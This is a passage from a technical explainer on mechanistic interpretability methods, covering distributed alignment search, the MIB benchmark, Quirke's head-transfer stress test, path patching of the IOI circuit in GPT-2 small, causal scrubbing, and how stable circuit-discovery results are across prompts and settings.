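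- "The man" gives b = (−3, −1).
- "The woman" gives a = (3, −1).
- A patch along (1, 1)/√2 adds (3, 3) to b, giving (0, 2).

The number coordinate is now positive, so the model writes "are". By this test, the model would seem to choose the verb by gender. In the earlier subspace illusion, the output direction was inactive on normal inputs, but here the model uses the number coordinate all the time. Sutter, Yao and colleagues report finding such features with DAS in a syntactic agreement task and in two-digit addition, using linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations.

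The equal-value control misses this example because swapping between two sentences about men changes nothing, as predicted. Patching the whole component catches it, as with the subspace illusion, since the activation becomes (3, −1) and the verb stays singular.

These objections narrow the use of causal abstraction. A failed prediction is evidence against the proposed alignment, but a successful one is evidence for it only if the map is simple and the same search fails on an untrained network and on a false algorithm.

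### The MIB benchmark

One part of *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), uses a shared set of tasks to compare methods for locating causal variables. The other part compares methods for finding circuits.

Its addition task shows what a good prediction looks like. The hypothesis is that the model carries the one, as in written addition. The base input is 17 + 25 = 42, where 7 + 5 produces a carry. The source input is 30 + 47, which has no carry. Replacing the base's carry with the source's lack of one should make the model answer 32. This is neither the correct answer for the base nor the source's answer of 77, so a patch that only copies the source's answer would fail the test.

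The methods differ in how they divide up the activation. DAS learns its directions from the algorithm's predictions. Three others start from existing units, namely neurons, principal components (the directions in which activations vary most) or the features of a sparse autoencoder, and learn which of these to swap. The simplest swaps the entire activation. These are the average IIA scores across layers for Llama-3.1-8B, with the best layer in brackets:

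| Method | Position of the right option in a multiple-choice question | Language of a named city | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 78 (93) | 60 (66) | 52 (66) |
| Selected neurons | 57 (66) | 57 (59) | 52 (64) |
| Selected principal components | 65 (76) | 49 (53) | 47 (61) |
| Selected autoencoder features | 56 (66) | 48 (53) | 41 (60) |
| Whole activation | 49 (69) | 48 (58) | 35 (46) |

DAS did best overall, which is unsurprising because it is the only method that learns new directions from the proposed algorithm. Autoencoder features were generally no better than plain neurons, although researchers train autoencoders to find more meaningful units.

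The carry results were weak for every method. Mueller and colleagues report only faint signs of success for Llama, and results for the smaller Gemma-2-2B were at chance. The models may add without a carry variable, or they may represent one non-linearly, and the scores are consistent with either.

The benchmark also tested the four IOI heads in GPT-2 small that write a signal about the repeated name. The best assignment of roles to whole heads gave the name's position to heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 and its identity to head 8.10. DAS predicted the logit difference somewhat better by using directions within the heads, which agrees with the earlier evidence that a head can be too large a unit for a role.

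*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a follow-up competition in which non-linear variants of DAS scored higher than ordinary DAS on several tasks. For the variable representing a city's country, average IIA in Llama rose from 58 to 70. Added flexibility doesn't always raise the score, since the one non-linear variant tested on the carry variable scored 53, against 54 for ordinary DAS. All the entries in this part of the competition came from one team. Arad and colleagues cite the flexible-map objection and call for more controls, because the method might have learned the variable itself instead of finding it in the model. Ranking methods by IIA alone doesn't distinguish between these two possibilities.

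### Quirke's stress test

The tests above begin with a precise algorithm. Many papers instead give a head a looser role, such as "selects addition", because removing the head damages the behaviour, its activation contains relevant information, and restoring that activation repairs the damage. Quirke asked whether heads that pass these three tests also carry the operation into another prompt.

The study used three instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and five families of simple computation:

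- arithmetic
- comparisons, such as which number is largest
- properties of numbers, such as odd or even
- dates
- clock times

Each family had 25 prompts. Quirke applied four tests:

1. **Necessity.** Zeroing the head's output at every position must damage the target family more than any other family.
2. **Decodability.** A linear classifier must be able to read task information from the head's activation.
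3. **Repair.** After the ablation, restoring the head's own clean activations in the same prompt must undo most of the damage. Restoring prompt positions and answer positions separately shows when the model needs the head.
4. **Transfer.** Moving the head's activation from a prompt that requires one operation into a matched prompt that requires another must shift the answer towards the source's operation.

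The transfer test is an interchange intervention in which the variable is the requested operation. Its controls check for other information the patch might carry. The same-computation control takes the activation from a differently worded prompt that requires the same operation as the target. The same-answer control takes it from a prompt that requires a different operation but has the same answer. Quirke also patched some prompts with their own activations, which should have no effect, and counted a transfer as real only if it changed the top-ranked answer.

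The results for time problems in Qwen looked promising. Ablating the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875 nats, making it about 6.5 times less probable. The largest drop for any other problem family was 0.486 nats. For the leading head, 0.0, restoring activations at prompt positions reversed 82% of the damage, compared with only 6% at answer positions, so the head seems to matter while the model reads the question.

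Quirke then moved this head's activation from a prompt about adding time into one about subtracting it. This raised the log-probability of the source prompt's answer by 1.209, making that answer over three times as probable. The same-computation control, in which the operation didn't change, raised it even more, by 1.338. Other candidate answers also became more probable, including ones in an impossible format. The head carries broad information about the source prompt, and the test provides no evidence that it carries addition specifically.

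Other heads that passed the first three tests also failed to transfer the operation:

| Model and family | Head | Damage repaired from the prompt | Change in the source answer's log-probability | Reason for failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, times | 0.0 | 0.82 | +1.209 | The same-computation control rose by 1.338 |
| Llama, number properties | 0.5 | 1.00 | +0.001 | No effect |
| Llama, comparisons | 8.11 | 0.95 | −0.210 | Wrong direction |
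| Llama, comparisons | 6.4 | 1.04 | −0.015 | Slightly wrong direction |
| Mistral, dates | 25.12 | 1.02 | +0.001 | No effect |
| Mistral, comparisons | 8.1 | 0.95 | +0.126 | A same-relation control had a similar effect |

The decodability test was fairly easy to pass, which makes some of these failures less surprising. In Mistral, a classifier on the selected heads recognised the prompt's family 91% of the time. But the comparison the prompt asked for could be decoded from head 8.1 alone only 4% of the time, so there was little reason to expect that head to transfer it. Randomly chosen heads from the same layers separated the families at least as well as the selected ones.

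Quirke ran the full transfer test in only about 8 of the 15 planned combinations of model and family, though these include every model and every family. The main results lack complete confidence intervals. They also cover only attention heads and small sets of heads, so MLP layers or directions in the residual stream might still carry a transferable operation.

A failed transfer is informative only if the test would have detected a real one. Quirke ran two positive controls:

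- **A known function vector in Qwen.** Adding the vector to a prompt that didn't specify the task raised the success rate from 0.267 to 0.800. When the prompt explicitly requested the opposite, the vector had no effect.
- **A small transformer trained on addition and subtraction.** In one of three training runs, the network developed a compact state for the operation. Adding the right direction to the residual stream made the network switch operation in 94% of cases, compared with 33% for the strongest random control. The other two runs developed no strong state and were inconclusive.

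Neither control matches the main experiment, where one head's activation has to override an instruction that the rest of a large model still has access to. A head could carry the operation and still fail to change the output because the rest of the model uses the original instruction. Quirke therefore concludes that some of the four kinds of evidence can be present without the others, and doesn't claim that these models have no transferable operation state.

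An extension to two-step problems has the same limits. In Qwen, a direction in the residual stream clearly separated addition from subtraction in problems like (a ± b) × c. Adding it never produced the other operation's answer in 32 attempts to switch from addition to subtraction and 32 to switch the other way. The upper confidence limit on the success rate was about 11%, which rules out a large effect for this direction at this site. However, one of the two switches barely affected the output.

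Transfer can succeed when the state is known to exist. In *Fixed-Interface State Transfer Reveals Reuse in Controlled Routing* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-2 had to choose between adding, subtracting and copying. Copying the state at one early position from a run that used a trained control signal gave 80% accuracy, compared with 82% in the original run and 33% expected by chance. Because the researchers had trained the signal, this shows that the method can move a compact state, but it doesn't show that ordinary prompts create one. Generating several tokens required copying state from much more of the prompt.

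### Wording

| Result | Licensed claim | Not licensed |
|---|---|---|
| Both swaps in the addition example give the predicted answers, on many held-out inputs | "On these inputs, the site affects the output as a stored value of a + b would." | "This component adds a and b." |
| A linear map reaches high IIA, and fails on an untrained network and on a false algorithm | "These directions behave like the proposed variable on the tested pairs." | "The network uses this algorithm and no other." |
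| A flexible map reaches 100% IIA | "This map can align the network with the algorithm." | "The network implements the algorithm." |
| No method in MIB clearly locates the carry | "These methods did not locate a carry variable." | "The model does not carry the one." |
| Restoring head 0.0 repairs 0.82 of the damage, but its transfer does no better than the control | "The model needs this head while reading these time problems." | "This head selects addition." |
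| None of the tested heads passes all four of Quirke's tests | "The study did not establish a transferable operation state in these heads." | "These models have no such state." |

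## Isolating a path between components

A path claim is a claim that an effect travels from a named sender to a named receiver by a stated route. In IOI, for example, the claim might be that heads in layers 7 and 8 affect the answer by changing where head 9.9 attends. To test a path claim, researchers change the signal on the stated route and hold the other routes fixed.

Mueller and colleagues note that causality researchers define a mechanism as a causal chain from a cause to an effect. A list of components that mediate the effect leaves out the causal links between them, so researchers have to test those links separately.

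### Important components without a connection

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, use a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to the residual stream:

output = x + f₀(x) + f₁(x + f₀(x))

If f₀ and f₁ both matter a great deal, patching each layer's output would show a large effect for both, whether or not f₁ uses what f₀ writes. Although f₁ comes later, it may read only directions of the stream that f₀ doesn't write to, in which case the two layers work in parallel.

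The input x appears four times in the formula, once for each path through the network. Giving each appearance its own label separates the paths:

output = x₀ + f₀(x₁) + f₁(x₂ + f₀(x₃))

A researcher can now replace x₃ with a value from another prompt and leave the other three unchanged. If the output stays the same, f₁ doesn't use f₀'s output to distinguish these two prompts.

### A toy network

Suppose a network computes b = 2a, then c = b, then y = a + b + c. Raising a from 0 to 1 raises y from 0 to 5, by three routes:

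| Route | Change in y |
|---|---|
| a → y | 1 |
| a → b → y | 2 |
| a → b → c → y | 2 |

Ordinary activation patching at b instead measures the combined effect of the two routes that pass through b. With a at 0, setting b to 2 also makes c equal 2, so y becomes 4. A network that computed y = a + 2b, with no c, would give the same 4 when patched at b and the same total of 5.

### Path patching

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to find the IOI circuit. It takes four forward passes for one sender and one receiver. This table shows how these passes isolate the link from b to c in the toy network and the link from head 7.9 to head 9.9 in GPT-2 small. The receiver in GPT-2 small is head 9.9's query, the vector at the current position that the head uses to select which positions to attend to.

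| Pass | Toy network | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run a = 1 and save b = 2. | Run a prompt with three unrelated names and save the activations. |
| 2 | Run a = 0 and save all values. | Run the matching IOI prompt and save the activations. |
| 3 | Run a = 0 with b set to 2, and save the resulting c = 2. | Run the IOI prompt with head 7.9's output from pass 1. Freeze all other heads at their outputs from pass 2, recompute the MLP layers and normalisation, and save the query that head 9.9 would have. |
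| 4 | Run a = 0 with b back at 0 and c set to 2. The result is y = 2. | Run the IOI prompt with only head 9.9's query replaced. Recompute everything after it and measure the logit difference. |

Freezing the heads in pass 3 blocks routes such as 7.9 → 8.6 → 9.9. The MLP layers between the two heads can still respond, so the "direct" path includes every route from 7.9 to 9.9 that avoids other heads. An MLP layer could contribute to the effect without appearing in the circuit. Wang and colleagues found that removing any single MLP layer after the first had little effect, but removing all of them together lowered the logit difference to −1.1.

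Pass 4 controls only how the signal enters head 9.9. From there it can take any route to the output, and later heads can react to it, including through self-repair.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues generalised the method to sets of complete paths. Testing every path separately is hopeless. A signal in GPT-2 small can pass through or skip 12 attention layers and 12 MLP layers, which gives 2²⁴ routes, about 17 million, before counting individual heads and positions. A researcher instead lists the paths that supposedly matter and gives them the original prompt, while all the others receive a different prompt. The score is

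share explained = 1 − D_listed / D_none

where D_listed is the average change in the output when only the listed paths receive the original prompt, and D_none is the average change when no path does.

This score measures whether the listed paths are enough to explain the behaviour, not whether they are all the paths the model uses. If the output is the majority vote of five identical components, any three of them explain 100% of the behaviour. In one test on GPT-2 small, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that 8 of the 144 attention heads recovered 98.0% of the loss with the MLP layers left intact, but the other 136 heads may still contribute.

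### Which path effects an experiment can measure

The concept of a path-specific effect comes from causality research, where controlled experiments often can't measure such effects. Suppose a drug changes blood pressure, which affects the heart both directly and through the kidneys. To isolate the kidney route, the kidneys must respond as if the patient had taken the drug, while the heart otherwise responds as if the patient had not. No patient can be in both states, and because patients differ, comparing treated and untreated groups doesn't generally show what the combination would produce either.

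*Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) derived conditions under which experiments can determine the effect along a particular path. Blood pressure is a problem here because it lies on both the path under study and a path the researcher wants to exclude. Statisticians call such a variable a recanting witness.

In the toy network, b is a recanting witness, because isolating the route through c requires b to be 2 for c and 0 for y. Researchers can easily arrange this in a neural network by running it on both inputs, saving every value, and feeding different values of b to different components.

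Researchers still have to choose a baseline for the other routes, because paths can interact just as components can. Suppose the last step of the toy network is changed to y = a + b·c. Raising a from 0 to 1 still raises y from 0 to 5. If the other routes stay at their values for a = 0, setting c to 2 has no effect, because b is 0. If they stay at their values for a = 1, resetting c to 0 lowers y from 5 to 1. The effect of the path through c is therefore 0 or 4, depending on the baseline.

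The choice of the second prompt also matters. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave GPT-2 small prompts such as "The organization estimates that 40-", which it continued with a number 88.1% of the time. When they added random noise to the input of the paths through head 5.6, the rate fell to 82.5%, and for head 6.1 it fell to 83.9%. When they substituted a different number instead, the rates were 88.0% for head 5.6 and 88.3% for head 6.1. These heads probably help the model recognise that the token is a number, which noise can obscure but a different number does not.

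Paths can also cancel each other. If f₀ writes −x into the stream, changing x on only the direct path or only the path through f₀ alters the output, but changing it on both has no effect. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore give all the supposedly unimportant paths the same second prompt, so that paths that cancel in normal use also cancel in the test.

### The IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues found seven classes of heads by working backwards from the output:

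| Class | Heads | Claimed function |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to the correct name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Write against the name they attend to |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn the name movers' attention away from the subject |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Detect that the subject's name has appeared before |
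| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Detect the same repetition using the token after the first occurrence |
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about each token to the next position |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Mostly take over when the name movers are missing |

"Interpretability in the Wild" first patched the path from each head to the logits. Only a few heads in the last layers had large effects. Patching the three name movers lowered the logit difference, and patching the two negative name movers raised it.

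The name movers give the correct name 59% of their attention on average, and Wang and colleagues next looked for what directs them to it. A signal can enter a head through its query, its keys (the vectors at earlier positions that the query is compared with), or its values (the content that the head copies). They concentrated on the query. The values seemed to need no further explanation, because the name movers' weights copy names in general. The correct name's key probably contains little information about the task, because the name comes early in the sentence, before the repetition that identifies the subject.

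Wang and colleagues patched the path from each head to the name movers' queries, which singled out the four S-inhibition heads. When they patched all four at once, the name movers attended more to the subject and less to the indirect object. This is good evidence for the route, because the intervention changed both the final answer and the name movers' attention in the expected way. It doesn't show that the query is the main way task information enters the name movers, because they didn't run the same test on the name movers' keys and values.

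They then repeated the procedure on the S-inhibition heads. The strongest signals came from the duplicate-token and induction heads, through the values at the second "John". The induction heads depend on the previous-token heads, whose signal enters through the keys at the token after the first "John".

A further experiment examined what the S-inhibition heads write. Their output could contain the subject's name, its position, or both. Wang and colleagues replaced it with outputs from sentences in which one or both signals were different, and found that a simple sum fits the results fairly well:

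logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Each variable is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the inverted one, and the name variable is 0 for an unrelated name. Inverting both signals moved the logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". The position signal is more than twice as strong as the name signal. However, this experiment used ordinary activation patching, so the signals could also have affected the answer through paths that bypass the name movers' queries.

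If the account is correct, the model should make more errors when both names repeat. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23.4%. Adding an extra mention of the subject instead gave an error rate of 0.4%. This supports the claim that the model relies on repetition, but any other circuit that detects repeated names should also produce this result.

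### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues tested the whole circuit in isolation by mean-ablating every head outside it. Let F(M) be the full model's average logit difference, F(C) the circuit's, and F(C − K) the circuit's after removing a set of heads K.

**Faithfulness** is measured by the gap between the model's score and the circuit's, F(M) − F(C). For the 26-head circuit, the gap was 0.46 against a model score of 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance. A circuit with half as many heads, which leaves out the backup heads, the negative name movers and a few others, had a gap of only 0.1, so faithfulness alone is no reason to prefer the larger circuit.

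Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that errors can also cancel in this measure. If the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 3, and the circuit's are 2 and 5, both averages are 3.5. The circuit then looks perfectly faithful, although it is wrong by 2 on each prompt. Taking the absolute error on each prompt before averaging avoids this.

**Completeness** is meant to reveal missing parts. If a model has two redundant circuits, either one is perfectly faithful alone, but an explanation that includes only one is incomplete. If we remove that circuit's heads from both the model and the explanation, the model still works but the explanation doesn't. For a complete circuit, the gap F(M − K) − F(C − K) should therefore be small for every subset K of the circuit.

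There are far too many sets to test all of them. Removing random sets or entire classes produced only small gaps for the 26-head circuit but much larger ones for the smaller circuit. Wang and colleagues then searched for the worst cases by adding heads to K one at a time. This produced gaps of up to 3.09 for the 26-head circuit, or 87% of the original logit difference, and gaps about as large for the smaller circuit. The worst sets mixed heads from several classes and didn't reveal an obvious missing part.

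**Minimality** checks that every head is needed. For each head v, Wang and colleagues looked for a set K such that removing v as well as K noticeably changes the logit difference. Every head passed, with a change of at least 1% of the original logit difference. Removing S-inhibition head 8.10 after the other three S-inhibition heads lowered the logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24. For the backup heads 9.0 and 11.9, it fell only from 0.45 to 0.41.

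The test counts a change in either direction. With name movers 9.9 and 10.0 already removed, removing head 9.6 improved the circuit's logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11, and the head still passed.

Other published circuits may also contain unnecessary parts. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) applied statistical tests to six circuits and reported that removing 20% of the connections from two of them made little difference to how well they approximated the model.

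Wang and colleagues' three criteria evaluate sets of heads with every connection among those heads intact, including connections that nobody has proposed. A high faithfulness score is therefore not evidence that the S-inhibition heads act through the name movers' queries; that evidence comes from path patching. Scores on the criteria also vary with settings such as the ablation method.

### The same connections without an intervention

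In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) looked for the IOI connections without changing any activations. Their method, UNPACK, runs the model once and treats the attention weights and MLP activations from that run as fixed. The signal entering each component is then a sum of contributions from earlier components. UNPACK traces credit for the answer backwards through these sums, with separate results for queries, keys and values.

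Starting from the receivers that Wang and colleagues had identified, Chen and colleagues ranked the earlier heads by their contribution on 100 IOI prompts:

| Receiver | Expected sender | Median rank | How often it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers' queries | S-inhibition heads | 1 | 100% |
| S-inhibition heads' values | Duplicate-token heads | 1 | 95% |
| S-inhibition heads' values | Induction heads | 2 | 96% |
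| Induction heads' keys | Previous-token heads | 3 | 98% |

The method also distinguished between a head's different inputs. As inputs to the name movers' keys, the S-inhibition heads had a median rank of only 10.

The two methods could have disagreed, because UNPACK measures how much a component contributes in a normal run, while path patching measures the effect of changing its signal. A component that adds the same large vector on every prompt receives high credit from UNPACK, but swapping its output between prompts has no effect. Components in layer 0 seem to behave roughly this way, since they received high credit both on IOI prompts and on control prompts with three different names.

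The ranking excludes layer 0, which contains heads 0.1 and 0.10, two of the circuit's three duplicate-token heads. When Chen and colleagues included layer 0, some of the expected senders fell in the ranking. Because the method started from known receivers and didn't have to find the circuit by itself, the result is a check on existing claims.

Comparing IOI prompts with the controls helped separate task-specific contributions from constant ones. In layers 2 to 6, the expected senders appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often on the controls, while the strongest other components appeared at most 19 points less often. In layers 7 and 8, where the S-inhibition heads are, the drop for the expected senders was only about 15 points, so the comparison is weakest for the route into the name movers' queries.

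### Causal scrubbing

Path patching tests where signals travel, but a full explanation also includes what each signal represents. *Causal Scrubbing* (Redwood Research, 2022) describes a way to test both. The researcher writes the explanation as a graph and matches its parts to parts of the network. An algorithm then makes every replacement of activations that should preserve the network's behaviour if the explanation is right.

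For example, suppose a network receives three numbers and reports whether the first or the second is greater than 3. According to the explanation, component A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines the two results, and nothing else matters. On the input (5, 6, 7), this permits two kinds of replacement:

- A's activation can come from (8, 0, 4), because the first number is greater than 3 there too.
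- Any input to A other than the first number can come from a random example, as can the activations of unused components.

The algorithm works backwards from the output and makes all such replacements together. If performance falls, the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

Redwood Research tested an explanation of a small transformer that decides whether a sequence of brackets is balanced. Two partial versions, each describing some of the heads in detail, recovered 88% and 84% of the performance, and the combined version recovered 72%. Even 72% overstates the explanation's quality, because 0% on this scale is the loss from randomly shuffled labels, which is very high for a confident model. The combined version had a loss of 1.22, worse than the 0.57 from ignoring the input and always predicting the overall share of balanced sequences.

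A false explanation can also pass the test for several reasons:

- **Correlated features.** If two features nearly always occur together in the data, the test can't show which one a component detects.
- **Missing opposition.** The negative name movers lower the score on IOI. Leaving them out of an explanation makes the remaining parts look more effective, which can hide the absence of some other important component.
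- **Cancellation.** *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* used artificial networks with known mechanisms and found false explanations that recovered the full loss, because the replacements helped on some inputs and hurt on others.
- **Lost correlations.** Replacing two related signals independently can remove harmful variation and improve the score.

Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, wrote in a comment on Redwood Research's post that its main contribution was negative results about interpretability, including "mediocre" results on IOI. He doubts that researchers can produce very faithful explanations of models beyond toy ones. A commenter replied that the explanation of modular addition held up well under the same kind of test, but that network is tiny, so they could both be right.

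### Wording

One successful path patch with suitable controls is enough to find a path. Calling it the main path requires measuring the alternatives on the same prompts with the same baseline. Calling it the only path requires ruling out all the others, including combinations that work only together. Ruling them all out is possible in the toy network but not in GPT-2 small.

| Result | Licensed claim | Not licensed |
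|---|---|---|
| Patching b in the toy network changes y by 4 | "Routes through b can carry a change of 4." | "The path from b to c carries a change of 4." |
| Patching the S-inhibition heads' signal to the name movers' queries lowers the logit difference | "On these prompts, a path from the S-inhibition heads to the answer runs through the name movers' queries." | "This is the main path from the S-inhibition heads to the answer." |
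| One route has a much larger effect than every measured alternative | "This is the main path among those tested, with this baseline." | "This is the only path." |
| The output stays the same when only the listed paths receive the original prompt | "These paths are enough on the tested prompts." | "The model uses no other paths." |
| The 26 heads alone keep 87% of the logit difference | "These heads are enough for most of the average effect when the others are replaced by their averages." | "These heads communicate by the proposed routes." |
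| UNPACK ranks the S-inhibition heads first in the name movers' queries | "Among heads outside layer 0, these contribute most to the queries." | "The model needs this connection." |
| An explanation passes causal scrubbing | "The permitted replacements did not lower average performance." | "The explanation is correct and complete." |

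## Whether the result survives other defensible settings

The results so far each come from one experiment with one set of choices. A second researcher who checks such a result can do one of three things:

- **Replication:** keep the model and all the settings, and draw a new sample of prompts from the same source.
- **Robustness:** keep the claim, and change a setting, such as the ablation type or the metric, to another that a competent researcher might have chosen.
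- **Generalisation:** test the claim on new kinds of prompts, tasks or models, which is a separate level of evidence.

Claims at every level need the first two. How much a patch recovers depends on which prompts the researcher sampled and how they corrupted them. Even an analysis of the weights, which needs no prompts, depends on choices such as which vectors to multiply by the OV matrix.

A claim can be correct even if different settings give a different result. For example, restoring head 9.9 and noising it had very different effects, and both results were correct answers to different questions. A claim should specify any setting that changes the result, and it should hold under any reasonable choice of the settings it leaves out.

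### New prompts, same settings

Automated circuit discovery programs score every edge (a connection between two components), average the scores over many prompts, and keep the highest-scoring edges. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much an edge's score varies across prompts. The standard deviation was often about half the mean with exact patching in GPT-2 small, and often larger than the mean with a gradient estimate instead. A slightly different sample of prompts can therefore change which edges are kept.

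To see how much the circuits change, they drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts, with repeats allowed, and ran the discovery program on each. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Across three models and three tasks, the average was 0.56. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72% of their edges. With newly generated prompts, the average was 0.79. They tentatively propose 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

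Such instability doesn't prove that the model lacks a single best circuit. Larger samples or exact patching might remove some of it.

### Intervals that allow for early stopping

Researchers often check a result while the experiment is running and stop when it looks convincing. An ordinary 95% confidence interval doesn't account for this, because its 5% chance of missing the true value applies to a single sample size fixed in advance. A researcher who checks after every 100 prompts has many chances to stop on a misleading result.

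Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, applies a stricter tool to patching results, the anytime-valid confidence sequence. This is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true average. The simplest version divides the permitted error δ = 0.05 among the sample sizes:

δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²), with half-width √(ln(2/δₙ) / 2n)

The shares δₙ add up to 0.05, so the guarantee holds whenever the researcher stops, but the interval is wider. After 2,000 prompts, its half-width is 0.070, compared with 0.030 for an interval of the same type with the sample size fixed in advance.

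A second version of the interval is much narrower when scores vary little. It is based on a hypothetical gambler who bets against each possible value of the average. If a value is correct, the bets against it are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20. The interval therefore excludes every value against which the gambler has reached that multiple. On IOI in GPT-2 small, this version reduced the half-width after 2,000 prompts to about 0.005.

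With this version, Asiaee needed only 357 prompts to certify that restoring a 13-head circuit in the corrupted run gives an average recovery of at least 0.95. Restoring just three name-copying heads met the same standard after 840 prompts. Both certificates are valid, so they can't be used to decide which circuit is the better account of the mechanism.

These certificates also apply only to the chosen metric and intervention. Asiaee compared a small image classifier with a simplified version that kept 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer. When each of those neurons had a 10% chance of taking its value from another image, the two networks gave the same answer 99.0% of the time. At a 50% chance, they agreed only 68.9% of the time, so a certificate for the 10% setting would not cover the 50% setting.

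A researcher who tests 20 circuits and reports the best one also needs a correction, such as dividing the permitted error by 20. Asiaee says the method solves the estimation problem but does not establish whether the explanation captures the right causal structure. The method therefore addresses replication but not robustness.

### Choices that move the result

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed how much settings matter by retesting the IOI circuit, which keeps 87% of the model's logit difference in the original test. Together with later work, their results suggest six choices to check:

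- **Corruption.** When Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts with random noise, changing the amount of noise changed the circuit they found.
- **Ablation value.** Replacing the heads outside the IOI circuit with activations from another prompt gave lower faithfulness than replacing them with averages.
- **Metric.** Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Dividing the averages gives 80%, but averaging the two percentages gives 125%. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores for the IOI circuit with the second method.
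- **Nodes or edges.** When they ablated individual edges instead of whole heads, at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median score rose well above 100%. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found that keeping all the outgoing edges of each selected component, instead of only the selected edges, could raise a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.
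- **Threshold.** The cut-off determines how many edges survive. In the same study, moving it one step up or down changed circuit size by a factor of two to three.
- **Circuit size.** Large circuits overlap more by chance, and a small circuit can share only a small part of a large one.

The ablation value can even determine which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, in which one edge carries only token positions. Positions are the same in every prompt, so replacing the edge's signal with one from another prompt has no effect, and by that test the edge doesn't belong in the circuit. Setting the signal to zero destroys the position information, so the edge is then included. They conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts is undefined until the researcher specifies the ablation.

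### Thousands of analyses of one task

These studies mostly changed one or two settings at a time. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied seven together to see whether the final written claim would stay the same. The practical motivation is the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic. Two competent analysts who use the same software on the same model should file compatible statements.

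Mahale studied the indirect object identification (IOI) task in GPT-2 small, combining different discovery objectives, ablation methods, corrupted prompts, metrics, thresholds, prompt variants and random seeds. Every option came from published software, and Mahale registered the plan of 18,480 combinations before the main run. One of the seven discovery objectives crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations. In 8,279 of these, no circuit passed the threshold rule, so 7,561 produced a claim.

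A fixed program, the claim map, turned each circuit into a statement of its dominant layers (early, middle or late) and its size (sparse, moderate or distributed). The most common statement, at 41.1% of the total, was that the behaviour depends on a distributed circuit in the early layers. The next, at 28.5%, was that it depends on a sparse circuit in the late layers.

The main measure is the flip rate, the share of pairs of analyses that give different statements:

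flip rate = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / N(N − 1)

Here N is the number of analyses and n_c is the number that give statement c. If three analyses give "early" and one gives "late", the flip rate is 1 − 6/12 = 0.5, because three of the six pairs of analyses differ.

| What Mahale held fixed or removed | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Same random seed | 73.1% |
| Same ablation method | 70.1% |
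| Same metric | 59.4% |
| Size removed from the statement | 57.3% |
| Size removed from the statement, and only circuits of equal size compared | 27.1% |

The seed selects the prompts, so varying it is a form of replication, and it made almost no difference here. The metric mattered most of the seven choices, but most pairs would still conflict even if everyone agreed on a metric. Mahale set 20% in advance as the threshold for instability, and even the last row is above it.

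### How far the result depends on the claim map

The boundaries between the size classes matter little. The flip rate stayed between 70% and 77% with nine other ways of dividing the circuits by size, and dropping size entirely lowered it to 57%. Circuit size itself matters much more. Comparing only circuits of equal size, with size still in the statement, lowers the rate from 73.2% to 27.5%.

That lower figure, the 27% average, is also hard to interpret because about nine tenths of the equal-size pairs consist of two 10-edge circuits or two 10,000-edge circuits. The statements differ in 45% of the 10-edge pairs and in none of the 10,000-edge pairs, since a circuit that large touches nearly every component. For circuits of 20 to 2,000 edges, the rate is between 34% and 58%. The average therefore understates the disagreement at the circuit sizes researchers would find most useful.

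The claim map may also exaggerate the disagreement because Mahale describes "early layers" and "late layers" as contradictory. The circuit that Wang and colleagues described runs from duplicate-token heads in layer 0 to name movers in layers 9 and 10, so one analysis could capture mostly the first steps and another mostly the last, and both could be correct about their part. The two statements contradict each other only if both are meant to describe the whole mechanism.

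Circuit size also affects the overlap figure. A 10-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 10,000-edge circuit has an overlap of only 0.1% with it, and pairs of these sizes make up about 18% of the total. The median overlap of 4% between pairs of circuits is therefore good evidence that their lists of edges differ, but weaker evidence that their mechanisms do.

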